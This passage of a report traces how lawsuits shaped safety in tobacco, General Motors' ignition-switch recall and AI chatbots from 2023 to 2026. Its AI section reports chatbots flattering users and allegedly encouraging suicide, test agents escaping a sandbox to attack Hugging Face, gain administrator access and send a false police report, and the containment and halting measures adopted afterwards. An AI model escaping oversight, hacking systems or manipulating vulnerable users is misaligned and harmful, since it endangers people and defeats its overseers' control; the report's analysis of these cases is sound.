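Settlement money also funded a national foundation, which used its "truth" advertisements to tell teenagers how the industry had misled people, sometimes using the industry's own documents. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002. This may be the best evidence that disclosure itself improved health, although other influences on youth smoking were also changing.

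The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 24% in 1998 to about 11% in 2023. The settlement probably explains only a modest part of the fall, because smoking had been declining since the 1960s, and taxes, indoor smoking bans and changing attitudes also contributed.

### The racketeering judgment of 2006

The federal government sued the companies in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law and asked for $280 billion of their past profits. An appeals court ruled in 2005 that the law allowed only remedies that prevent future violations, which removed the financial threat before the trial ended.

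At the trial, British American Tobacco's head of research strategy testified that the company had worked since the 1950s to make cigarettes less risky, but that lower-tar cigarettes were the only change it had brought to market that satisfied both health authorities and smokers (*Written Direct Examination of Graham Read*). Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had marketed these cigarettes as healthier while knowing that smokers compensated by inhaling more. She found that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about disease, addiction and second-hand smoke, and that lawyers had played "an absolutely central role" at every stage.

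Kessler banned terms such as "light" and "low tar", extended public access to company documents and ordered the companies to publish corrections. After years of appeals over the wording, the corrections began appearing on television and in newspapers in November 2017. None of her orders required the companies to change the cigarettes themselves. Makers replaced "light" with the names of colours, so Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold.

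### Cigarettes that go out by themselves

State legislators changed the design of cigarettes, starting in June 2004, when New York began requiring ones that are less likely to set fire to a bed or sofa. In the official test, a laboratory places 40 lit cigarettes on layers of filter paper, and no more than a quarter may burn to the end. Manufacturers passed the test by adding narrow bands of less porous paper. When the burning tip reaches a band, less oxygen gets in, and the cigarette usually goes out unless someone is puffing on it.

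Every state had a similar law in force by 2011. Rebecca Yau and Stephen Marshall compared states before and after adoption, and reported in 2014 that the laws were associated with a 19% fall in deaths from house fires. That estimate may be too high, because smoking and furniture were also changing. But states adopted the laws at different times, which makes the comparison stronger evidence than a national trend.

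Lawsuits did little to make cigarettes less likely to start fires. Courts usually dismissed claims over cigarette fires because everybody knows that a lit cigarette can start one, and in the 1980s fear of liability discouraged the industry from working on the problem. Philip Morris introduced a banded version of its Merit brand in 2000, before any state required it, but the rest of the market changed only when the law required it.

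### Federal regulation

Litigation contributed more to federal regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, partly on the basis of documents showing that companies controlled nicotine levels. In the 1997 proposal, the companies accepted FDA regulation, among other concessions, in exchange for legal protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency needed new powers from Congress, and Philip Morris then supported a bill to grant them. The resulting Tobacco Control Act of 2009 preserved smokers' right to sue.

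The act lets the FDA set standards for what is in a cigarette, but the agency cannot ban cigarettes or require zero nicotine. The act itself banned fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes. The FDA did not propose a limit on nicotine until January 2025, when it suggested a level about 95% below that of a typical cigarette. The act also let cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 stay on the market without a safety review, while a new product, even a less harmful one, generally needs the agency's permission.

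### Heated and vaporised nicotine

The biggest change in nicotine products came from outside the tobacco industry. Hon Lik, a Chinese pharmacist, developed an e-cigarette in the early 2000s that turned nicotine liquid into vapour without burning tobacco. Users inhale far fewer toxic chemicals than smokers, although the long-term risks remain uncertain. The small firms that first sold e-cigarettes had no past customers who could sue them, so they had no reason to share Liggett's fears about XA. When the FDA tried to block imports as unapproved drug devices, sellers sued and won in 2010.

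Philip Morris International launched its main heated-tobacco device, IQOS, in Japan in 2014. Cigarette sales there roughly halved over the next decade. Japanese smokers had never won damages from a tobacco company, so fear of lawsuits in Japan cannot explain why the product succeeded there first. Japan restricted nicotine vaping liquids, which left heated tobacco with less competition.

American litigation may have helped indirectly. Once companies had admitted that smoking causes cancer, as Philip Morris did in 1999, selling a safer alternative no longer contradicted their defence. The settlement also unintentionally gave e-cigarettes a price advantage, because its payments apply to cigarettes but not to vaping liquid.

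Lawsuits had a more direct effect on how companies sold e-cigarettes. In 2019, 27.5% of American high-school students said they had recently vaped, many of them using Juul. States and families sued, and Juul agreed to pay more than $1 billion to states and to stop marketing to young people. It had already withdrawn most of its flavours under pressure from both regulators and plaintiffs.

### The Canadian settlement

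In 2015 a Quebec court ordered three Canadian companies to pay smokers more than C$15 billion. The companies lost most of their appeal in 2019 and then sought protection from their creditors. This also halted the provinces' suits for treatment costs. An Ontario judge approved a C$32.5 billion settlement in March 2025. Provinces and territories are to receive about C$24.7 billion of it, and smokers and their families more than C$6 billion.

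After a large initial payment, the companies pay a share of their after-tax profits, starting at 85%, until they have paid the full amount. A levy on profit gives them less reason to raise prices than a levy on each pack, because the most profitable price before the levy is also the most profitable after it. The formula excludes profits from alternatives such as vaping, so companies have some incentive to move smokers to those products. But the total is fixed, so a company that earns less from cigarettes mostly postpones its payments.

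The Canadian Cancer Society objected that the deal did too little to reduce smoking. The deal also gives the provinces a financial interest in cigarette profits for perhaps twenty years. American states have had a similar interest since 1998, and NAAG's *MSA Payment Information* lists their payments through April 2026.

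## General Motors' ignition switch, 2001 to 2015: legal caution inside an engineering firm

Decades of lawsuits had taught General Motors' staff that what they wrote could cost the company money in court. Its lawyers did not run its engineering, whereas cigarette companies' lawyers had deliberately taken control of research. In 1981 a General Motors lawyer found Edward Ivey's memo on the cost of deaths in fuel fires. According to *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016), the lawyer wrote that the company would never want plaintiffs in a fuel-fire case to learn who Ivey was. Plaintiffs obtained the lawyer's comments too, in a 1998 Florida case over a 13-year-old boy who had burned to death, and the jury awarded his family $33 million. The $4.9 billion *Anderson* verdict followed a year later, while General Motors was developing a new family of small cars.

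### A switch that turned too easily

In these cars, a small spring-loaded plunger held the ignition key in the "run" position and determined how much torque, or turning force, would move the key to "accessory". An internal presentation by General Motors (2014) gives the specification as 20 newton-centimetres, plus or minus 5. McSwain Engineering (2014), which worked for a family suing the company, measured only 9.24 in a 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt. A later replacement switch, with a plunger 1.6 millimetres longer, measured 17.57.

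A bunch of keys pulling steadily on the ignition key three centimetres from its axis would have to weigh about 310 grams to turn the weaker switch and about 600 grams to turn the stronger one. If a pothole briefly tripled the pull of a 150-gram bunch, it could therefore turn the weaker switch but not the stronger one. A driver's knee could also turn the weaker switch.

When the key slipped, the engine stopped and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The air bags also stopped working, because engineers had designed them not to inflate in a parked car.

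### How a hazard became an inconvenience

The supplier, Delphi, warned General Motors about the switch before production began. In February 2002 a Delphi engineer reported torque as low as 9.5 newton-centimetres but said a fix might crack parts or cause electrical trouble, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. Ray DeGiorgio, the General Motors engineer responsible, was already frustrated with what he called "the switch from hell". He told Delphi to leave the torque alone if raising it would ruin the switch, and approved the part. The engineering society ASCE (2014) notes that nobody else had to review his decision and that he did not tell management about it.

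By 2004 customers were complaining that their cars stalled while moving. According to a chronology by General Motors (2014), engineers closed one report that October without action because the part "met requirements". The part did not meet them, but the investigators didn't know that. A second investigation, in June 2005, lasted five days. That November the company advised dealers to have customers lighten their key chains, and offered an insert that turned the slot in the key into a hole, so that the key ring could not slide outward, where it had more leverage.

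The board later hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the company took so long to recall the cars. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told senators that engineers knew about the stalls but did not realize that turning the key to "accessory" disabled the air bags. They classified the fault as a "customer convenience" issue and rejected several fixes because there was "no acceptable business case".

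That label allowed employees to consider cost. They told Valukas they understood that cost should not be a factor once they had identified a safety problem. For an inconvenience, they could weigh the cost of a better switch against the benefit. In Hand's terms, they compared the burden of the precaution with a loss that left out the deaths.

Their mistake is hard to excuse even if they did not know about the air bags. In 2005, an employee whose car had shut off at 45 miles an hour after hitting a pothole wrote to colleagues, "I'm thinking big recall." The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* points out that stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls, and that General Motors had itself lost a lawsuit over whether loss of power was a safety defect. The company also played down the loss of power steering in 2005, but in 2010 it recalled thousands of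 cars for that problem alone, according to Claims Journal (2014).

### A better switch with the old part number

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a new plunger and spring. Delphi had created the design five years earlier, and the change cost nothing, according to Automotive News Europe (2014). The change made later cars safer. But DeGiorgio did not change the part number, so nothing in the records showed that older cars had a different switch.

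Investigators later noticed that the accident data changed markedly with the 2008 model year and could not work out why. DeGiorgio told them that the switch had never changed. He has since said, including under oath, that he does not remember authorizing the change or keeping the old part number, according to Fortune (2014). Repair shops also had no easy way to tell the two switches apart, so General Motors eventually had to recall another 823,788 newer cars that mechanics might have fitted with the old part.

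There is no good evidence that DeGiorgio was thinking about lawsuits when he kept the old part number, or that a lawyer advised him. But a new number would have drawn attention to the cars already sold. Castaing had complained that juries take a quick improvement as an admission of fault, and an unannounced change avoids that risk.

### Words to avoid

NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), which settled the regulator's case over the late recall, reproduces slides from a January 2008 General Motors training session for interior engineers. Most of the session was about preventing defects. The slides list late design changes and incomplete testing as causes of past recalls, and describe stricter internal limits for head injuries. A single crash test of interior trim, which had previously passed with a head-injury score of 867, now had to score 680 or less.

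The session then turned to writing. Engineers should avoid a long list of "judgment words", which ranged from "dangerous" and "failure" to "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus". The slides suggested replacements for some common ones:

| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Defect | Does not perform to design |
| Good or bad | Above, below or exceeds specification |

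Some of this was sound engineering advice. "Visible crack 25mm long" is more useful than "failed". The advice also had a clear legal purpose, since one slide showed a memo that lawyers had used at trial against the rival carmaker that wrote it. General Motors had reason to worry, because jurors tend to punish written risk analysis.

But the guidance also discouraged engineers from saying that a fault was dangerous. It listed "This is a safety and security issue" as an example of a comment that does not help solve problems. Federal law requires a carmaker to notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety, so "safety" and "defect" were the words most likely to lead to a recall. An engineer who wrote "condition" instead might describe the fault accurately without telling anyone it was urgent.

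The 2008 slides came too late to explain why engineers misclassified the stalls in 2004 and 2005, though they may have put older habits into writing. They are better evidence of how General Motors wanted its files to look than of what caused the delay.

Some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. According to Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, which quotes Valukas's report on this, Valukas called the belief an urban myth. The belief still left many meetings without clear records. Tobacco lawyers had given explicit instructions about documents, whereas General Motors employees acted on a rumour about what lawyers wanted. Staff also described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

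### One settlement at a time

GM's lawyers began to see accidents and claims related to the switch in early 2006, according to ACC Docket. They handled the claims case by case, and settlements below $5 million did not need the general counsel's approval. Together, the claims gave the lawyers evidence of a pattern that no single case would reveal, but nobody made sure that engineers acted on it.

By 2011 General Motors' outside lawyers were warning that juries might award punitive damages because the company had left the problem unsolved for so long. In theory, liability prompts a firm to act through warnings like this. The company assigned an investigator that August, but Valukas found that the work then languished.

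Regulators missed the defect too. According to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA reviewed air-bag failures in Cobalts in 2007 and 2010 and decided both times that it had too little data to open a formal investigation. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* summarizes a congressional inquiry that criticized the agency, which had itself commissioned a report explaining the link to the ignition switch.

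The breakthrough came from a lawsuit by the parents of Brooke Melton, who died in Georgia in 2010 after her Cobalt's switch slipped. In 2013 an expert working for their lawyer took apart an old switch and a newer one and found that the part had changed. General Motors had investigated for years without making this simple comparison. As with the Pinto, litigation contributed most by uncovering information.

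General Motors then took another ten months to recall the Cobalt. According to NHTSA (2014), someone at the company asked what the rush was. Staff met on December 17, 2013 but did not agree to report the defect, and they did not meet again until January 31. The first recall, on February 7, 2014, covered 619,122 cars. By the end of March, the total had reached almost 2.2 million in the United States.

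### What Valukas did and did not find

Valukas and his colleagues interviewed more than 230 people and collected over 41 million documents. They found that one engineer had approved the weak switch and later concealed its replacement, that other engineers had misunderstood how the car worked, and that committees and lawyers had left the problem unresolved.

Valukas's investigation found no conspiracy to hide the facts and no evidence that any employee had traded safety for lower costs, according to the company's summary in DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. But Valukas also wrote that he could not rule out an effect from cost-cutting, since the company had cut engineering staff heavily and engineers believed they had no money for improvements.

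Critics gave reasons to be cautious about these findings. Insurance Journal (2014) noted that Valukas chaired a law firm that already worked for General Motors. The Center for Auto Safety complained that he had interviewed nobody about the original 2001 decision to use the shorter plunger. At a June 2014 hearing, Representative Tim Murphy objected that the report did not reveal whether company lawyers had knowingly withheld information in earlier lawsuits (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016). The Meltons' lawyers said that documents they had obtained did show a cover-up, according to ABA Journal's *Documents show GM knew of ignition-switch issue*. The missing meeting notes also make the lack of evidence less meaningful.

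The criminal case went further than Valukas on the final two years. In September 2015 General Motors admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to regulators and the public from spring 2012 to about February 2014, according to *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*. It also admitted misleading consumers (Justice Department, 2015). Prosecutors charged the company with a scheme to conceal the defect but charged no individuals. The evidence from before 2012 fits confusion and neglect better than a plan, but after that the company as a whole knew enough to warn its customers and did not.

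### What the delay cost

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| NHTSA penalty for late notice, 2014 | $35m (the legal maximum) |
| Compensation fund for deaths and injuries | About $595m |
| Criminal settlement, 2015 | $900m |
| Settlement of most civil suits, 2015 | $575m |
| Settlement with car owners, 2020 | $120m |

These payments total about $2.2 billion, or roughly $860 for each of the 2.59 million cars that Bloomberg (2015) says the company recalled. A trust left over from General Motors' 2009 bankruptcy paid up to $50 million of the owners' settlement, according to the plaintiffs' law firm Hagens Berman. The $2.2 billion excludes repairs. General Motors also announced many unrelated recalls in 2014, and by May it put the cost of that year's recalls at $1.7 billion.

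The compensation fund, run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries. General Motors had earlier acknowledged only 15 deaths. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the fund required less proof than a court would and ignored any fault by the driver, but the company's figure was probably much too low.

The fund also paid for crashes that happened before the bankruptcy. In court, General Motors argued that the bankruptcy sale had freed the new company from many older claims over the switch. A federal appeals court rejected this defence in 2016 because the company had not warned owners about the defect, and General Motors lost some of its legal protection as a result.

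### The reforms and whether they lasted

General Motors dismissed 15 people, including DeGiorgio, two safety officials and a company lawyer, according to Geier (2014). It also appointed a vice president for vehicle safety, added 35 safety investigators and moved recall decisions to senior executives, as Automotive Fleet (2014) reported. A new programme, Speak Up for Safety, encouraged employees to report hazards.

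NHTSA's *Consent Order* required training that expressly disavowed the 2008 guidance on wording. It also barred General Motors from delaying a recall meeting to wait for engineers to find a defect's precise cause or a remedy. Delays of that kind had kept the Cobalt on the road. Most of the order expired after three years, but these two commitments and the protected reporting system were to continue.

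There is little evidence on whether the reforms worked. General Motors completed its three years of supervision in 2017. Autoblog (2019) reported that the company's recalls had been falling, though experts thought it too soon to draw conclusions. The number of recalls is an ambiguous measure, because it can fall when cars get safer or when staff stop reporting faults. At a U.S. Senate hearing, Senator Claire McCaskill called 2014's record number "a good sign". In late 2025 General Motors still accepted anonymous reports through an online Speak Up for Safety form, but this is not evidence of how often managers act on them.

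General Motors handled two later recalls differently. From 2016 it repeatedly asked NHTSA to excuse it from recalling about six million trucks and sport utility vehicles with Takata air bags, whose inflators could explode as they aged. It argued from its own tests that the inflators in these vehicles were safe, but NHTSA refused in 2020. In 2021 the company recalled every Chevrolet Bolt it had built, about 140,000 electric cars, after battery fires that had killed nobody. LG, which supplied the batteries, later agreed to pay most of the cost.

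## AI, 2023 to 2026: the claims against developers and the changes to their products

AI developers have far less experience with product suits than General Motors, which had faced them for a century by the time it recalled the Cobalt. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and less than two years later a mother sued a smaller rival, Character.AI, over her son's death.

A chatbot uses a language model to reply to messages in everyday language. Developers first train the model on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further towards replies that people rate highly. To make the chatbot safer, they can retrain the model, add a second program that checks conversations for signs of danger, or limit who may use the chatbot and for what. They cannot fix it by replacing one bad part, as engineers could with an ignition switch.

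### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters and celebrities. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations, some of them sexual, with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that she claimed both strict liability and negligence, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him to take his life.

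Garcia also sued Google. Character.AI's founders were former Google engineers who had returned to Google in 2024 under a deal worth about $2.7 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*.

In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech under the First Amendment.

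Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue if Garcia's allegations were true, and no other court has to follow a trial judge's ruling. The court that had decided *Evans* took nearly a decade to accept even *Larsen*, which came from an appeals court. *Character.AI Wrongful Death & Self-Harm Litigation*, an online legal guide from Humanoid Liability, therefore overstates Conway's ruling in saying that it "established" that chatbots are products.

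In January 2026, before any jury had heard the evidence, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, on undisclosed terms. No court has therefore decided whether the app's design was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death.

### The suits by ChatGPT's users and their families

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT, which he first used for schoolwork, became his closest confidant and acted as a "suicide coach" (Fortune, 2026). They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the company never cut off the conversations. If so, OpenAI could already detect the danger and lacked only a rule for acting on it. OpenAI has denied that its product was responsible for his death.

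By December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court was handling 33 suits against OpenAI together, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most claim strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. In one of the newest, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT drew Mathias into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. Habib also alleges that when Mathias asked about killing himself, the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services.

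Some plaintiffs allege injuries other than death. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several plaintiffs, says two adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, developed psychosis after months of manipulation by ChatGPT. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes another suit, in which a pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment before he had a massive blood clot in his lungs.

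Some of the injured never used the chatbot. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* covers three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss them, partly on the ground that ChatGPT is not a product. It argues in San Francisco that ChatGPT is a service, and the question was still open there too at the start of December. If OpenAI wins on this point, the strict liability claims would fail, but the negligence claims could survive because people can also sue a careless provider of services.

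Chatbots leave transcripts, which gives plaintiffs an advantage that smokers did not have. Habib could count 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three of his son's sessions. A transcript records exactly how the chatbot behaved, but it can't show whether the user would have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently. Suicide usually has several causes, and a lonely teenager may talk to a chatbot for hours because he is already ill.

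### Ten states

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's Office also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and seeks to hold him personally liable. The complaint has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance, and asks for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The total would depend on how a court counted violations. If it counted one for each of 100,000 Florida children, the maximum would be $1 billion.

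Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, in separate cases that share lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse it of making false claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and built models that flatter users and imitate emotion to keep them talking.

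Deception is easier to prove than wrongful death because a state need not show that ChatGPT caused a particular injury. But deception claims may do less to improve safety. A company can avoid misleading the public by making its product as safe as promised or by promising less, and fear of lawsuits led cigarette makers to promise less when they advertised "light" brands.

California sued on November 16 over a different danger, which Iowa had also raised in a separate count.

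### Agents that got out of their tests

An AI agent carries out tasks in many steps, for example by running programs and visiting websites, instead of only answering questions. Developers usually test powerful agents inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep mistakes from affecting anyone else.

In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from such an environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards during testing, missed earlier signs of escape and assured the public that it watched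 such tests closely. It also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

California relies on unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that lets officials ask a court to end a danger to the community without proving each person's losses. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by handing over mostly public material and redacted messages, a charge that CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) also reports. These are allegations, but the dispute matters for safety because outsiders may learn of an escape only from the company's own records.

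A few days before California sued, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites news reports that AI agents had entered or tried to enter other organizations' systems, including a university's library and a government health database, and that one had sent a false report to the police. The examples in its opening pages involve OpenAI and Anthropic, while the case against all five rests more on their own leaders' warnings about catastrophic risk. The nonprofits want a court order and no damages.

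Both suits were only weeks old in early December, and no court had ruled on them.

### Claims and changes in order

| Date | Claims and incidents | Changes to products or testing |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | Garcia and other families sue Character.AI | Character.AI gives minors a separate, more restricted model |
| April–May 2025 | Conway lets *Garcia* proceed | OpenAI withdraws a flattering version of its GPT-4o model |
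| August–September 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October–November 2025 | More families sue OpenAI | OpenAI retrains ChatGPT for crises; Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors |
| January–February 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle | OpenAI introduces age prediction and retires GPT-4o |
| June–October 2026 | Nine states sue OpenAI; its agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI pauses some training and tightens containment |
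| November 2026 | California and the four nonprofits sue | OpenAI publishes its new containment and review rules |

A suit filed after a product change cannot explain that change. An earlier suit may have caused it, but the dates alone do not establish this, because reporters, regulators and legislators took up the same deaths within weeks.

### Character.AI and minors

Character.AI's first changes still let teenagers use the platform. In December 2024, it moved them to a model with stricter filters on sexual and violent content and began reminding users when they had been chatting for an hour. It also added pop-ups that directed people to mental health resources.

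These measures did not work well. In 2025, researchers for ParentsTogether Action, a campaign group, spent 50 hours on the platform using accounts registered to children and recorded 669 interactions they judged harmful, or about one every four and a half minutes. The group wanted tighter rules and chose its own definition of harm, but even a fraction of that rate would be high for a service that had just redesigned its protections for minors.

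On October 29, 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, who could still make stories and videos. To identify minors, it combined its own age-estimation software with checks by an outside firm. Ending these chats removes the danger for every minor whom the system correctly identifies, so it is more reliable than a filter. But it doesn't make the chatbot itself safer, and it does nothing for a 19-year-old in the same state of mind.

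Fortune observed that the ban "may also protect it from further legal action". Lawsuits were probably one cause, but the company cited news reports and questions from regulators. Senators had proposed a ban on AI companions for minors the day before, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots that month. The company said minors made up less than 10% of its users, so it had little to lose in sales.

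### Flattery and crises

OpenAI's best-documented safety failure came before anyone had sued it over a death. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised terrible ideas and encouraged delusions, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited sycophancy. People like agreement, so training a model on their approval teaches it to agree. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because its other results looked good.

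OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and public ridicule is enough to explain that speed. It later began testing for sycophancy before releases. Its next major model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, almost three weeks before the Raines sued. OpenAI reported that with GPT-5, flattering replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% on its own test.

Competition then worked against the pressure from liability. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so many users missed the older model's warmth that the company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It did not retire the model from ChatGPT until February 2026. By then several lawsuits had blamed GPT-4o's design, so liability may have contributed to the decision, although OpenAI said few people still used the model.

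Changes to how ChatGPT responds to users in crisis followed the Raines' suit much more closely. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. A model may correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but give answers that go against its training after hundreds of messages. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had consulted more than 170 mental health experts and retrained the model to recognize distress and steer people towards help. In OpenAI's own test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of replies met the company's standard, up from 77%.

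OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the 9% that failed is not an estimate of how often real conversations go wrong. But many people are at risk. The company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million it had at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Outside tests have been less encouraging. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about self-harm and similar subjects to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. It judged 53% of GPT-5's replies harmful, against 43% of GPT-4o's. The test came before the October retraining and bypassed ChatGPT's extra safeguards, so it is weak evidence about the current product. In November, after the retraining, psychiatrists at Stanford and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT and three rivals. They found that the chatbots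 dealt better with explicit mentions of suicide than with subtler signs of illness, and that they did worse as conversations grew longer, a weakness OpenAI had acknowledged in August.

### Parental controls and age prediction

OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued and launched them a month later. Linking a parent's account to a teenager's automatically reduces graphic and sexual content for the teenager. The parent can also block ChatGPT at certain hours or turn off its memory of past conversations. If software detects signs that the teenager may be in acute danger, trained staff review the case and may notify the parent. This process fills part of the gap the Raines describe between flagging a message and acting on it.

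The controls work only if the parent knows about them and the teenager cooperates. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, got around them within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. The suit is the most likely reason for the controls, given the timing, but in September the Federal Trade Commission also demanded information from seven chatbot companies about how they protected children, and a Senate committee heard from Garcia and Adam's father.

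OpenAI introduced age prediction in January 2026. It is meant to catch teenagers whose parents have not set up parental controls. A model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account, the hours when the user is active and the user's stated age. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT applies the teenage restrictions. Adults misclassified as minors can lift the restrictions by proving their age to an outside company.

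Adjusting such a system to miss fewer minors makes it restrict more adults by mistake. Suppose a service has 10 million users, including 1 million minors. If the model recognizes 90% of the minors and mistakes 5% of the adults for minors, it leaves 100,000 minors unprotected and restricts 450,000 adults. A company that expects to pay damages for injured children has a reason to choose a more cautious setting, even if that annoys more paying customers. Liability could therefore affect the choice of setting even if it did not lead the company to introduce the system.

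Mathias Habib died after all these measures were in place. His father's complaint alleges that the safeguards were insufficient, and if its account is accurate, they failed in at least one case of the kind they were meant to prevent. One case cannot show how many others they prevented. OpenAI has the conversations that researchers would need to estimate that number, but it has no reliable record of what happened to the users afterwards.

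### Containing the agents

OpenAI responded to the loss of control in July with changes to its testing. It paused some training for two weeks in August, then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it describes what replaced the old arrangements:

- **Containment.** Frontier training has no live internet access, so an agent that escapes its own environment should still be unable to reach outsiders. OpenAI's strongest models continually look for ways out so that engineers can close them.
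- **Halting.** A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.
- **Release review.** A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. Teams must also write safety cases, which set out the evidence that a system is safe enough.

Cutting off the internet is the most convincing of these because it does not depend on the model's behaviour or on anyone noticing a problem. The 35-second halt would have helped less in July, because someone must first see a reason to use it, and the attack went on for more than two days because nobody at OpenAI knew about it. A safety case can force engineers to look for weaknesses, but it can also become a document that mainly shows a court how careful the company was.

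The description and the 35-second figure come from OpenAI. California alleges that the company had also promised secure sandboxes and close monitoring before July, so outside testing would be very useful here.

The pauses came before California's suit, though OpenAI could easily have foreseen one. According to California's complaint, OpenAI's agents had also broken into the company's own internal systems and obtained administrator-level access. Better containment protects OpenAI as well as others, so self-interest may explain more of this change than of the changes to ChatGPT.

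### Harms that the suits reach

Nearly all the private suits concern an identifiable person who was seriously harmed, usually psychologically or by suicide. Product liability law is best suited to such cases. The potential damages are large enough for lawyers to take them on, and a jury can compare the transcript with what a safer chatbot might have said.

If a chatbot makes millions of people slightly lonelier or worse at thinking for themselves, no single user has a claim worth bringing, and few could prove the cause. The eight states mention harm to critical thinking, as Bernard and Hendrix note, but as one example in suits about deception. A proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data shows another way to combine small claims, though it doesn't address the effects of the company's chatbot.

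Catastrophic harm is even harder to address through lawsuits, because a person usually cannot recover damages for a disaster that has not happened, and afterwards even a very rich developer might be unable to pay for it. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September 2026 that lawyers doubted anyone could sue in time. The four nonprofits are now testing this by asking for a court order before a catastrophe happens, citing the agent incidents as evidence that the danger has begun. To grant the order, a judge would have to decide how developers should build and test their most advanced systems, which resembles a regulator's job more than a jury's.

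### Who pays when the developer fails

Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023. It now reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million.

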